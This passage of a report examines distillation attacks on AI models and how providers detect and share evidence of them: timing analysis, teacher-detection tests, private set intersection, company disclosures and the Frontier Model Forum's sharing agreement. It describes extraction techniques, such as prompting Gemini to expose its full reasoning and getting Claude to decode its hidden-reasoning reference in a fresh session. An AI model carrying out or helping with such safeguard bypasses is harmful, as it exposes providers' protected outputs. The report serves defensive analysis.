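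Khilar started with 20% of a campaign's accounts and ranked all the others by how closely their timing fitted with those accounts' timing. After 20 minutes of traffic, a campaign account ranked above an unrelated one 92–100% of the time for several kinds of dispatching software. The tests included a live system with 742 accounts and a commercial service's log with up to 3,069. That log also contained two real groups, of 46 and 56 accounts, that seemed to take turns. The timing doesn't show what they were doing, and a legitimate company that spreads its work over several accounts looks the same.

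These results suggest that even a short list of confirmed accounts could be valuable. A provider that received one would still have to match some detail from it to a few accounts on its own service, then search outward from those. If one program drives accounts at several providers, timing could in principle link them, but Khilar did not test this. The providers would also have to exchange precise times for individual requests, which would reveal a good deal about their business.

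### Testing the suspected student

Another approach is to examine the model that an extractor is suspected of training. Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, ask which of several possible teachers a student learned from. Most of them work at universities, and one is at OpenAI. Their method compares the student with an earlier version of itself. For each text that a candidate teacher wrote, they calculate

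score = (loss of the earlier version) − (loss of the student)

where the loss measures how badly a model predicts the text, averaged over the small pieces of text that it reads. The teacher with the highest average score is the likeliest source.

The subtraction matters because some teachers' writing is easy for any model to predict. In an invented example, the earlier version has a loss of 1.10 on teacher A's texts and 0.90 on teacher B's. The later student's losses are 0.80 and 0.75. The student still predicts B better, but it has improved by 0.30 on A and only 0.15 on B, so A is more likely to be its teacher.

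Rawat and colleagues trained 24 students from four base models, three teachers and two sets of prompts, and kept the 19 whose performance improved. The method identified the correct teacher from four candidates every time. Using the student's loss without the subtraction never identified two of the three teachers. The method also identified DeepSeek-R1 as the teacher of seven publicly available models whose makers openly used its outputs.

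Choosing the best match from a list is easier than deciding whether the student learned from any of the candidates. To decide that, the team required the leading candidate to beat the runner-up by a set margin on two sets of prompts. They then removed the true teacher from the list and counted how often another candidate passed the test.

| Students tested | Detected with the true teacher on the list | Wrong teacher named with the true one removed |
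|---|---|---|
| Laboratory students, margin set using the same teachers | 13 of 19 | 0 of 19 |
| Laboratory students, margin set using other teachers | 13 of 19 | 5 of 19 |
| Public models taught by DeepSeek-R1 | 6 of 7 | 0 of 7 |

All six misses in the laboratory involved the same teacher, a Llama model that does not write out its reasoning. The five wrong answers appeared only when the team had set the margin without examples from the teacher in question. Developers therefore have a reason to cooperate on such tests. If each supplied sample outputs from its own models, the tester could set the margin properly and would be less likely to leave the true teacher off the list.

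A simpler test from the same work uses a quirk of OpenAI's o1 and o3 models, which produce unusual typographical characters more often than other models do. The team measured whether a student predicts o1's answers better with those characters intact than with plain codes in their place. All four students trained on o1's outputs showed a clear preference for the intact characters, of at least 0.057 on the team's scale. Three of nine comparison models that the team did not expect to have learned from o1 also showed a clear preference, but of at most 0.037. Rawat and colleagues regard the test as a cue, not proof.

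The main method needs more access than an ordinary customer has. The tester must see the probability that the student assigns to each piece of a given text, and must have an earlier version or a close relative of the student. The method also depends on the teacher's written reasoning. When the team used only DeepSeek-R1's final answers, the method never identified R1 as the teacher. For models whose reasoning is hidden, such as most of OpenAI's, probably only the developer could use this test or Chen and Du's.

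A watermark avoids the need to compare teachers, but the provider has to insert it before the extraction. Most watermarking schemes also change the distribution of the model's answers, according to *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling*, and later training can often weaken or remove the mark.

Where these conditions hold, outsiders can check the result. A university team can download the suspected student, its earlier version and an open teacher, then run the published code on public prompts and compare the scores. If the team disagrees with the choice of earlier version, it can try another. The check doesn't require anyone to reveal a customer's identity or rely on a developer's account of what happened.

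Outsiders can't verify an accusation based on account data, because a provider can't publish registrations, payment details and prompts without exposing its customers. If it removes those details and publishes only account numbers, outsiders have nothing to check. An auditor could inspect the originals under a confidentiality agreement, but everybody else would have to trust the auditor. Tests on student models are therefore better suited to public accusations, and account data is better suited to blocking a campaign while it is running.

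### Matching evidence without revealing it

Providers can compare payment cards without revealing the numbers by using coded fingerprints called hashes. A hash function turns text into a code of fixed length. The same text always gives the same code, and any change to the text gives an unrelated one.

Prompts are harder to compare in this way. Suppose one provider sees this:

> Explain each step of your reasoning before you give the tax owed.

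A second provider sees two paraphrases of it:

> Before you give the tax owed, explain each step of your reasoning.

> Show all your working, then state how much tax is due.

All three ask for the same thing, but each has a different hash, so an exact comparison finds no match. Even one extra comma would prevent a match.

A similarity hash can catch the reordered version. One kind, MinHash, breaks each prompt into overlapping groups of three words. The original prompt has ten groups, such as "explain each step" and "each step of". The reordered one also has ten, and the two prompts share eight of the 12 distinct groups, an overlap of 67%. The provider puts all possible groups in a random order and records, for each prompt, only the group that comes earliest in that order. The chance that two prompts have the same earliest group equals their overlap. If the providers repeat this with 100 agreed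 orders and exchange the results in coded form, about 67 of the 100 codes will match.

The other paraphrase shares no three-word group with the original, so MinHash does not match the two. Matching them requires comparing meanings, and Liu and colleagues chose embeddings for their detector because comparing the raw wording of queries is brittle. But an embedding that preserves enough of a prompt's meaning to match a paraphrase also lets the recipient work out roughly what the customer asked, so codes that are better at finding disguised prompts also reveal more about them.

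Even exact hashes can reveal the data they are meant to hide. The older type of internet address, IPv4, has only about 4.3 billion possible values, so a recipient with an ordinary computer can hash them all and look up every hash on the list. Adding a secret key to the hash prevents outsiders from doing this, but not other members, who need the key to make their own hashes.

Private set intersection deals with this problem. It lets two parties find out which entries their lists have in common while revealing almost nothing else. In a common version, each provider converts its entries to numbers and raises them to a secret power, keeping only the remainder after division by a large prime number. The providers exchange the results, and each applies its own secret power to what it receives. An entry on both lists ends up as the same number, because the order of the two powers makes no difference:

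(hᵃ)ᵇ = (hᵇ)ᵃ

In this example, the entry's number h is 2, the two secrets a and b are 3 and 5, and the prime is 23, which is far too small for real use. The first provider sends 2³ = 8, and the second raises it to the fifth power, divides by 23 and gets a remainder of 16. The second provider sends 9, the remainder of 2⁵, and the first cubes it and also gets a remainder of 16. With a prime hundreds of digits long, neither provider can feasibly work back to the other's unmatched entries.

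This method works well for payment cards and network addresses. It finds only exact matches, so to compare prompts, providers would have to apply it to similarity codes. It also can't verify that a list is genuine. A provider could enter thousands of guesses to see which ones its competitor holds, so members would need to limit list length and record who submitted what. Even a matched address may belong to a shared proxy.

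### A trial with several providers

Nobody seems to have published an experiment that pools evidence from several AI providers. The traffic experiments above used public datasets, a researcher's own servers or the log of a single service. They support the idea that linked accounts reveal more than separate ones, but they can't show how many campaigns target more than one company, or how often those companies would hold matching details.

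A trial would need some campaigns whose accounts are all known, since providers can't count the real campaigns they miss. Testers could run these with the providers' permission. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026) recommends that anyone testing a defence against distillation state the attacker's query budget, data budget and means of access to the model. These details would matter in a trial of detection too, because detecting a campaign of 2,000 queries at one provider is a different problem from detecting one of two million spread over four.

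The providers could first search using only their own data, then add matched cards and addresses, then shared prompt templates, and finally combined traffic. At each stage they would record how many more accounts they found, how many answers the testers had already collected, and how many innocent customers they would have blocked. The innocent traffic should include companies running benchmarks, which caused many of Khilar's false alarms. Training a student model on the collected answers would show whether earlier detection made a practical difference.

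For real campaigns, the exchange's operator could pass on a randomly chosen half of the signals at once and hold the rest for a few days. Recipients could later compare how many queries they answered from the accounts in each half before banning them. The delay would let some extraction continue, so the providers might reasonably limit it to weak signals. If the shared templates caught nearly as much as the combined traffic, a weekly list of them would provide most of the benefit at much lower cost.

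## What companies' own reports of extraction show

Without such a trial, evidence about real campaigns comes mostly from case reports in which one provider describes what it noticed on its own service. These reports can't show how common extraction is, but they give some idea of which companies warned others and how quickly.

### Microsoft's warning to OpenAI

In autumn 2024, Microsoft's security researchers saw people they believed might be linked to DeepSeek taking a large amount of data through OpenAI's API. Microsoft, OpenAI's technology partner and largest investor, notified OpenAI, and the two companies investigated. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Probing If DeepSeek-Linked Group Took OpenAI Data* (2025) made this public on 29 January, relying on unnamed sources. DeepSeek had released its reasoning model, R1, earlier that month.

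Bloomberg did not report the number of accounts or requests, or explain what connected the activity to DeepSeek. Its story appeared between one and four months after the activity was observed, but it is unclear how long Microsoft took to warn OpenAI. OpenAI said it was reviewing "indications that DeepSeek may have inappropriately distilled our models" and would share more as it learned more. David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, said on television that there was "substantial evidence" but did not describe any.

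Bilateral sharing was unusually easy in this case because the company with the evidence had invested heavily in the company that needed it. Bloomberg did not mention a warning to Anthropic, Google or any other developer.

### Three disclosures in February 2026

OpenAI made a fuller accusation on 12 February 2026, in a memo to the House Select Committee on China. It released the memo publicly the same day, according to *OpenAI Alleges China's DeepSeek Stole its Intellectual Property* (2026), a brief from FDD, a Washington think tank. The Taipei Times (2026) reported that OpenAI had begun raising the matter privately soon after R1 came out. That was about a year before the memo.

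In the main allegations, quoted in a Reuters story in The News, OpenAI said it had observed accounts associated with DeepSeek employees developing ways around its access restrictions and reaching its models through third-party routers that hid the source. It also claimed to know that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect outputs from "US AI models" for distillation. OpenAI could not have learned about code aimed at other companies' models by only counting requests to its own. The employees may have asked ChatGPT to help write the code, but that is a guess. The quoted passages describe methods but give no volumes.

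Google published a case the same day, in Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026). Gemini normally shows users a summary of its reasoning. In a campaign of over 100,000 prompts, someone told it to keep its thinking in the same language as the user's prompts, apparently to make it write out the full reasoning. Google inferred from the breadth of the questions that the aim was to copy Gemini's reasoning in languages other than English. The company said its systems detected the attack "in real time", but did not disclose how many prompts Gemini had answered by then.

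Google named no specific actor and attributed extraction attempts in general to researchers and private companies around the world. It published one line of the instruction and described its account as "a broad view" meant to raise awareness among organisations that run their own models. In its discussion of extraction, Google does not mention exchanging evidence with another developer.

Anthropic's post of 23 February was the most detailed of the three. Of the 16 million exchanges, Anthropic attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and just over 150,000 (less than 1%) to DeepSeek, the best-known of these companies.

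The evidence for these attributions also varied. DeepSeek's accounts sent synchronised traffic and shared payment methods, and Anthropic traced them to specific researchers through request metadata. In Moonshot's case, the metadata matched the public profiles of senior staff. For MiniMax, Anthropic relied on metadata and infrastructure, then checked the timing against the company's public product plans. A link to staff does not establish extraction by itself, because employees of an AI company might use a competitor's model for ordinary reasons. The case for extraction rests on the content of the prompts, such as requests to write out the reasoning behind a finished answer.

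Anthropic detected the MiniMax campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Anthropic says it had unprecedented visibility into the campaign, from data collection to the launch of the finished model, but doesn't disclose when it banned the accounts. A company that wants to identify an operator has some reason to keep watching, but other providers would benefit from an immediate warning.

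Anthropic also says in the post that it is sharing "technical indicators" with other AI laboratories, cloud providers and relevant authorities. None of the other February disclosures mentions sharing this widely. But Anthropic doesn't name the recipients or describe any terms, format or schedule, so it is unclear whether it means a standing mechanism or bilateral, ad hoc exchange. Anthropic also received information from industry partners, who corroborated some of the attributions.

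### Larger campaigns in spring and summer

In June, Anthropic accused Alibaba, which develops the Qwen models, of the largest known distillation attack on Claude. It made the accusation in a letter seen by Reuters, according to *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. In its September report, Anthropic put the campaign at over 151 million exchanges from May to July, so it had accused Alibaba privately before that period ended.

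That report covers campaigns by seven Chinese companies, and its details confirm several of the difficulties that theory and experiments suggest. At its peak, Alibaba's campaign sent nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts, or up to about 860 per account. Moonshot's traffic was much harder to notice. In one ten-day period, it forwarded almost 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude through 5,380 accounts, or about six per account per day. The customers thought they were using Moonshot's Kimi model and were asking real questions. Khilar doubts that query monitoring can catch this kind of traffic.

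Several extractors can also use the same accounts. When Anthropic banned Alibaba's first pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool. Some of the accounts had also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. Another provider that received a list of these accounts might therefore find a different company behind them, and would have to work out for itself who was using them.

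Moonshot and DeepSeek both got around a protection that makes Claude return a coded reference to its reasoning instead of the reasoning itself. They saved the reference, opened a new session and got Claude to turn it back into the full text. OpenAI's report on operators linked to Moonshot, published the same month, describes a very similar trick with encrypted reasoning. If Anthropic or OpenAI saw the method first, a description of it would have been useful to the other, and sharing it need not have exposed any customer's data. Anthropic does not disclose whether it exchanged such a description with OpenAI.

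Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, is the clearest example of an extractor moving between providers. According to Anthropic, Zhipu first tried to extract cyber capabilities from Claude Fable, Anthropic's best generally available model. When the safeguards led it to give up, it turned to another American laboratory's top model and used an older Claude model to grade that model's answers. This meant Anthropic could see signs of an attack on a competitor in its own traffic. Anthropic's report does not name the competitor or mention warning it.

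The same report is more specific about an earlier case, in which a Chinese app studio had used Claude to impersonate people on dating apps, and other companies' models for supporting tasks. Anthropic told those companies directly, shared some details with Apple and Google, and published the operators' domains and a network address. The section on distillation lists no such identifiers. Anthropic may have handled those details privately to avoid alerting the operators behind the distillation.

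Anthropic reports that SenseTime bought transcripts of other people's exchanges with Claude from data vendors. This adds evidence about the trade in logs, which Qian described as unverified. SenseTime also used Claude to write its distillation software and to launch and monitor training runs, which gave Anthropic an unusual view of the training. Anthropic also believes that MiniMax used a shell company to set up its own proxy service, offering only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, to collect exchanges.

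On 12 October, Anthropic reported that new safeguards had cut the amount of reasoning extracted from Claude by 90% to 99%. It now restricts the movement of reasoning between accounts, uses a two-stage classifier to block extraction requests, and charges for some blocked requests. The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* reports that the company also called for collaboration with other developers and cloud platforms. Clubic's *Anthropic pense avoir trouvé comment protéger Claude de ses copieurs* reports that Anthropic had banned tens of thousands of accounts, some less than two hours after a campaign began. Such fast bans protect other providers only if those providers are warned about as quickly.

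### Who was told

The table classifies each disclosure as public, bilateral, congressional or multi-party. "Multi-party" means only that a company claims, or the press reports, that the company told several kinds of recipient.

| Date and source | Kind of disclosure | Who was accused | Who else received evidence | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025, Microsoft and OpenAI | Bilateral, then press | Group possibly linked to DeepSeek | OpenAI, from Microsoft | Seen in autumn 2024 |
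| 12 February 2026, OpenAI memo | Congressional and public | DeepSeek | House Select Committee | About a year after first private warnings |
| 12 February 2026, Google report | Public | Nobody by name | None mentioned | Campaign recognised in real time |
| 23 February 2026, Anthropic post | Public and multi-party | DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax | Unnamed laboratories, clouds and authorities | MiniMax detected before its model's release |
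| June 2026, Anthropic letter | Private letter, then press | Alibaba | Recipient of the letter | During the May–July period counted later |
| September 2026, Anthropic report | Public and multi-party | Seven Chinese companies | Unnamed authorities and partners, "where appropriate" | About one to five months after the periods counted |
| September 2026, OpenAI report | Public and multi-party | Operators linked to Moonshot | Frontier Model Forum and government | Delay unknown |
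| October 2026, Anthropic post | Public | Zhipu and Moonshot among others | None named | Some bans within two hours |

ASIS International, an association of security professionals, reported in April 2026 that executives from OpenAI and Anthropic had also told the House Foreign Affairs Committee about extraction carried out from China. The committee can hold hearings and write laws about extraction, but it can't block the accounts used for it.

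Microsoft's warning is the only one in the table for which both the sender and the recipient are known. It is also the oldest, and it became public only because someone told Bloomberg about it. The table shows that companies have been much more willing to name suspected extractors than to name the companies they warned. Other exchanges may well have gone unannounced, so the table can't show that bilateral sharing is rare or that no regular exchange exists.

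The delays in the table are mostly delays in publication. Anthropic observed Xiaomi's campaign in March and April, and it appeared in a public report in September, but Anthropic could have warned other providers in April. Anthropic's reports don't give the two intervals needed to judge how well sharing works, which are the time from the first detection to the first warning and the time from that warning to the recipient's first ban.

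### What the counts measure

The number of exchanges is the figure most often repeated from these reports, but it is easy to misread. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) points out that Anthropic's September figures cover different periods. Dividing each total by the number of days it covers gives a rough comparison.

| Company | Exchanges counted | Period in 2026 | Average per day |
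|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | Over 23 million | May to July | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
| Zhipu | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |

DeepSeek's total is about half of Moonshot's, but its daily average is more than three times as high. Even this comparison is uncertain, because Anthropic may have counted DeepSeek's activity during two unusually busy weeks.

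The count for DeepSeek in those two weeks is also about 80 times the total that Anthropic attributed to it in February. DeepSeek may have extracted far more, or Anthropic may have become better at detecting extraction. By summer, DeepSeek had also begun sending some of its customers' coding requests to Claude, which adds exchanges quickly whether or not DeepSeek trains on all of them.

Exchanges also served different purposes, so the number of exchanges is not necessarily the number of training examples. Most of the exchanges that Anthropic attributed to Zhipu in one ten-day period cleaned up reasoning that Zhipu had already collected. Moonshot saved "at least a portion" of the exchanges it forwarded, so some may never have become training data. Alibaba used Claude partly to help build its own research systems. All of these uses may still have been against Anthropic's terms.

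A count is even weaker evidence of how much the student model improved. In Khilar's small-scale experiment, six times as many queries produced less than twice the gain. Anthropic reports that distillation produced significant gains in its own research with fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected. That makes a substantial effect plausible, but the report doesn't include the results of that research.

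The performance of the finished models doesn't show how much distillation contributed to them either. DeepSeek's technical report for its V4 model, which Uren quotes, puts it about three to six months behind the leading models. Nobody outside the company knows how far behind it would have been without outputs from American models, or how much its own engineers contributed. In April, Bloomberg's story in the Hindustan Times noted that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had not provided evidence of how much Chinese innovation depends on distillation. Anthropic has since claimed that Alibaba's transcripts helped to train Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7, but it published no test of those models that an outsider could repeat.

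### How far to believe the companies

All three companies gain from persuading officials that extraction is a serious threat. Anthropic argued in its February post that extraction strengthens the case for export controls on advanced chips, a policy it already supported. OpenAI's memo was titled "Updated Stakes for American-Led, Democratic AI", according to a citation in Mahmood's written testimony to the House Select Committee. Ars Technica's *Attackers prompted Gemini over 100,000 times while trying to clone it* (2026) describes Google's report as a self-assessment in which the company is both victim and hero.

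Some of the details are awkward for the companies that published them, which makes them more believable. Anthropic admitted that thousands of fraudulent accounts got past its checks and that outsiders had recovered reasoning it meant to hide. OpenAI and Anthropic have also separately accused both DeepSeek and Moonshot. These accusations usefully corroborate each other, but they aren't fully independent because the companies share information. The American agencies' advisory, which names five of the seven companies Anthropic named, may not be fully independent either, since it may draw on evidence from developers.

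Anthropic wrote in February that it was publishing to "make the evidence available to everyone with a stake in the outcome". It published only totals, descriptions of the traffic and one prompt that approximates the real ones. Outsiders can't tell from this how many innocent requests the totals include, though an independent auditor could check a sample and publish the error rate.

Later accounts sometimes go further than the companies' own reports. Mahmood lists Google among the companies that had accused Chinese firms of distillation attacks, citing Google's February report, but that report names no country in its discussion of extraction. Fortune (2026) wrote that Anthropic had accused the three laboratories of violating corporate law, whereas Anthropic alleged breaches of its terms of service and regional restrictions. According to an analysis in Just Security, the February disclosures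 make it clear that China's efficiency gains did not come from engineering alone. That is probably true, but the disclosures don't measure how much extraction contributed.

The accused companies have mostly not answered. DeepSeek and High-Flyer, the hedge fund behind it, did not immediately respond to Bloomberg in January 2025 or to Reuters a year later. None of the three companies in Anthropic's February post had replied publicly when TechInformed covered it. Alibaba had not responded to Global Times when its June article appeared. Z.ai did not immediately respond to Reuters in October, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*. Silence is weak evidence of guilt, because reporters often allow only a few hours for a reply and lawyers may advise against giving one.

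The fullest rebuttal came from Tian Feng, a former dean of SenseTime's Intelligence Industry Research Institute. He told Chen and Zhang that the accusations reflect anxiety about losing technological dominance and aim to hold back China's progress. He also said that distillation is common across the industry. Anthropic agrees that it is, but objects to covert use and fraudulent accounts, which Tian's quoted remarks don't address. Tian is also not a disinterested critic, since Anthropic named SenseTime three months later.

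Western critics often object that American developers trained on other people's work without paying for it. 404 Media made this point about OpenAI as soon as the DeepSeek inquiry became public. This is fair criticism of OpenAI's claim to be the injured party, but it has no bearing on whether DeepSeek took the data.

KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques* notes that Anthropic's October figures are its own measurements, taken on its own platform, so the drop they show doesn't rule out that extractors moved to other providers. Zhipu had done so a few months earlier. If OpenAI and Google counted extraction attempts for the same weeks in the same way, the three sets of figures would show how much of the traffic had moved.

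## What the Frontier Model Forum does in practice

The Frontier Model Forum is the only recipient that companies or reporters have named that brings several developers together. In March 2025, almost a year before the accusations of February 2026, its members signed an agreement to share information about threats. The text of the agreement does not appear in the Forum's *Publications* list. Outsiders know the agreement mainly from the Forum's summaries, one news story and the testimony of the Forum's executive director, Chris Meserole.

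### The agreement of March 2025

The Forum has had a mandate to set up trusted channels for safety information since its launch in July 2023. On 28 March 2025, it reported in *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* that every member had signed a voluntary agreement. Experts and lawyers from the member firms had spent the previous year working out with the Forum what the agreement should cover and which legal protections it needed. This process was slow, but members don't have to repeat it each time they have something to share.

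The agreement covers three categories of information:

- Vulnerabilities are flaws that could undermine a model's safety, security or intended working. Examples include jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards) and data poisoning (planting harmful material in a model's training data).
- Threats are attempts to manipulate a model or gain unauthorised access to it. Members can share information about possible attackers, their methods, and technical indicators of an attack.
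- Capabilities of concern are abilities that could cause harm on a large scale, such as helping to make biological weapons, carrying out cyberattacks or acting without human direction.

These categories have hardly changed since, and the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* page still lists all three. The stated purpose of the sharing is to manage serious risks to national security and public safety. That does not include losing customers to a cheaper competitor, although much of the harm extraction does to developers is commercial.

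### How an item reaches the other members

The Forum has not published a step-by-step procedure, but its documents outline one. Sharing is voluntary, so a member first decides whether to share. If the item fits one of the three categories, the member can send it through a private channel that the Forum maintains. The Forum describes legal and technical safeguards that keep the exchange confidential, protect members' intellectual property and ensure compliance with antitrust law.

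Information shared through the Forum goes to the teams at other member firms that build defences against the risk in question. In two early examples, members were publishing the findings anyway. When Anthropic published several jailbreaking vulnerabilities and OpenAI published its threat intelligence reports, the Forum helped notify researchers doing similar work at the other firms.

Recipients may use the information they receive only for certain purposes. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), an issue brief of 12 May, lists nine. For example, a member may use the information to improve its threat detection, compile profiles of threat actors, strengthen its safeguards, look for weaknesses in its own systems, or generate training data that closes a known safety gap in its models.

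These limits protect the sender from its competitors. Suppose one member warns the others that an extractor is collecting its model's answers about tax law. The recipients may search their own traffic for the same prompts, but they may not tell their sales teams that a competitor's model is evidently worth copying for tax work. Outsiders can't check whether members respect the limits, and the Forum describes no penalty for breaking them.

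The Forum also doesn't disclose whether its staff check an item before passing it on, whether a sender can hide its name or choose which members see the item, or how long delivery takes. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* called the agreement's implementation and use unclear. The list of permitted uses has since addressed part of that criticism.

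The most important gap for extraction may be how quickly shared information arrives. In its May brief, the Frontier Model Forum distinguishes information sharing from incident reporting (formally notifying an authority) and incident response (containing an incident while it happens). It treats sharing as a continuing exchange that prepares companies for future risks, and leaves response mainly to the affected developer. In slides with the same title, presented at a NIST workshop two days later, the Forum added that it is not involved in mandatory incident reporting.

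This scheme suits only some of the evidence from an extraction campaign. A description of a new trick for exposing hidden reasoning may be useful for months, so a channel built for learning should handle it well. But a list of proxy addresses can go out of date within hours. If an item has to wait for legal review or a monthly call, the channel will do little against operators who replace their accounts the same day.

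### Where extraction fits

None of the three categories explicitly includes extraction, but some evidence of it fits them. The trick that made Claude turn a coded reference back into its hidden reasoning bypassed a safeguard, so it would count as a vulnerability. Using fraudulent accounts from a country where Anthropic does not sell Claude is unauthorised access, so the accounts' network addresses would count as threat indicators.

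A properly registered customer who trains a competing model on a provider's model's answers is harder to categorise, because the provider authorised the access. A test result for a suspected student model also fits no obvious category, unless the student has dangerous capabilities of its own.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) argues that extraction threatens public safety because a student model can acquire its teacher's abilities without the teacher's safeguards. The Forum published this issue brief on 23 February, the same day as Anthropic's post about DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. A student that learns to write and run code over long tasks could help hackers, and one that learns scientific reasoning could help someone build a weapon. This argument would bring extraction within the purpose of the agreement, although the brief does not mention the agreement.

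The brief also provides a public vocabulary for extraction methods. An extractor can ask the teacher model for its reasoning directly, or submit another model's reasoning and ask the teacher to criticise and improve it. The corrections reveal how the teacher approaches the problem. An extractor can also ask the teacher to explain how it grades answers, including how it finds errors and weighs each factor.

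A more elaborate method uses a third model, which learns to tell the student's answers from the teacher's answers to the same prompts. The extractor then adjusts the student until the third model can no longer distinguish them. This gives the student feedback without the teacher grading its work, so a provider that looks for grading requests would miss it.

The Frontier Model Forum warns that each of these methods has innocent uses. It proposes no procedure for exchanging evidence and no joint countermeasures. The brief can help a security team recognise a type of prompt but contains no information about any particular operator.

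### What members have shared

The Frontier Model Forum first reported results in its *Progress Update* of 16 February 2026. Members had exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. They had also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data for dual-use prompts, which are requests about subjects such as biology or hacking that could serve good or bad ends. The update does not mention distillation, although OpenAI and Google had disclosed extraction campaigns four days earlier.

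In May, the Frontier Model Forum called the first year's results promising and wrote that shared information had led to concrete improvements at member firms. It gave no example from a named company. Only the Forum's staff and members can judge the results, and they have an interest in reporting success.

The Forum does not disclose how many items members have sent, how many members sent them, or how many account bans resulted. Meserole has argued that such channels should prioritize useful signals over volume, so a low count might show that members are selective. But without figures, outsiders can't tell whether members exchange evidence every week or twice a year. By publishing the number of extraction items and how many led another member to find something, the Forum would tell outsiders a good deal while revealing very little to extractors.

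### The exchange on distillation

Evidence that members use the Forum to share information about model extraction came from a Bloomberg story about an exchange between OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Only OpenAI confirmed the exchange. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) dates the story to 6 April.

OpenAI's confirmation makes it fairly certain that some exchange was happening, but it does not specify whether the companies shared addresses, prompts, descriptions of methods or only general impressions. The fuller text in the Hindustan Times adds that, besides detecting extraction, the companies wanted to identify and stop those responsible. It also reports that the exchange "remains limited" because the companies were unsure what antitrust guidance allowed them to share.

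Bloomberg named only three of the Forum's six members as participants. It did not name Amazon, Meta or Microsoft, although Microsoft had warned OpenAI about suspicious activity in 2024. These three may have taken part without Bloomberg's sources mentioning it. If they did not, the exchange lacked Amazon and Microsoft, whose cloud platforms host other developers' models.

Two days later, FDD's *The American AI Sector Bands Together To Stop Chinese Theft* (2026) called the effort a strong first step. It described the exchange as a plan the three firms had announced, which included reporting Chinese efforts publicly. Bloomberg reported neither an announcement nor a promise to publish, and its sources said the exchange had already begun. The available evidence suggests a less formal arrangement than the one FDD described.

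The exchange apparently continued after that spring, since Tom's Hardware reported that OpenAI also shared with the Forum its September findings on operators linked to Moonshot. There is no public record of what the other members did with those findings.

### What Meserole told Congress

Meserole testified on 4 June 2026 before the House Homeland Security Committee's subcommittee on cybersecurity and infrastructure protection, at a hearing called "The AI Security Landscape". In his prepared statement, *Written Testimony of Chris Meserole* (2026), he confirmed that all six members had joined the sharing arrangement. He called it a "side agreement", which suggests it is separate from the terms of membership. He also asked for clearer guidance on what companies may share under antitrust and export control law, and said guidance on distillation would be especially valuable.

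Meserole was more direct under questioning, according to the lightly edited transcript in *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security* (Hendrix, 2026). He told Representative Vince Fong that the information needed to counter distillation is spread across many companies. He said the Forum had taken a "fairly conservative approach" under antitrust law even to discussing how to identify distillation, and had "not had a conversation about how to counter it". He repeated the second point later, when the chairman asked about antitrust.

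Meserole's admissions are believable because they make the Forum look less effective. The reason he gave, antitrust uncertainty, is harder to assess. It may well have held members back, but it is also a convenient explanation for companies that would rather not help a competitor. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, which argues for changing the law, treats antitrust fears as a central obstacle but accepts that competition and personal rivalries may also limit cooperation. Meserole was speaking only for the Forum, so two members may have discussed countermeasures outside it.

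At the same hearing, Meserole estimated that similar capabilities used to appear abroad 12 to 18 months after American developers released them, but that the gap had fallen to about four to six months. He said a robust ecosystem for distilling American models had emerged over the same period, and he thought the two developments were related. The House Committee on Homeland Security's *AI, Cybersecurity Leaders Stress the Need for US Leadership* (2026) quotes this estimate but omits his subsequent remarks on antitrust.

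Meserole gave no dates or method for his estimate. Just Security cites a related comparison by Britain's AI Security Institute, which found that open-weight models trailed closed ones in cyber capabilities by six to ten months in 2025 and by four to seven months in mid-2026. The two sources roughly agree about the present gap, but going by the midpoints, Meserole's gap shrank by ten months and the institute's by two and a half.

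The two figures come from comparisons of different groups of models over different periods, so both could be right. Neither shows how much of the change came from distillation. Just Security reported that Meserole testified that distillation attacks had helped to narrow the lead, but his testimony was less definite.

### Detection without joint countermeasures

Bloomberg's report and Meserole's testimony are compatible, because companies can help one another detect extraction without agreeing on a response. Suppose one member sends the others 40 network addresses that an extractor used. A second member finds 12 of them in its own records, examines the accounts behind them and bans nine of those accounts. It used a competitor's information but decided on the bans alone, based on its own evidence and terms of service.

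An agreement among all six members to ban any customer that one of them reported would be a joint countermeasure. So would an agreement to hide their models' reasoning or to hold back new models for the same number of weeks. Such agreements would raise much more serious antitrust questions because competitors would be deciding together whom to serve and what to sell. The Forum's nine permitted uses carry less antitrust risk because they cover only what a member may do in its own work.

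Discussions of detection can easily turn into coordination on how competitors treat customers. When an engineer explains how she detects extraction, others will probably ask how certain she has to be before she bans an account. If several competitors settle on the same answer, they may have agreed on a common policy towards customers. This could explain why the Forum was cautious even about discussing detection.

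Members can still act alone, and doing so sometimes protects others. Sandra Joyce, who leads Google's threat intelligence group, told the same hearing that Google had taken down a residential proxy network called IPIDEA in January. Such networks route traffic through household internet connections so that it appears to come from ordinary users. According to Hendrix's transcript, Joyce said the operation had disrupted more than 500 threat actors, who used the network for distillation and to hide their locations. If some of them were also targeting OpenAI or Anthropic, those companies benefited without having to discuss anything with Google.

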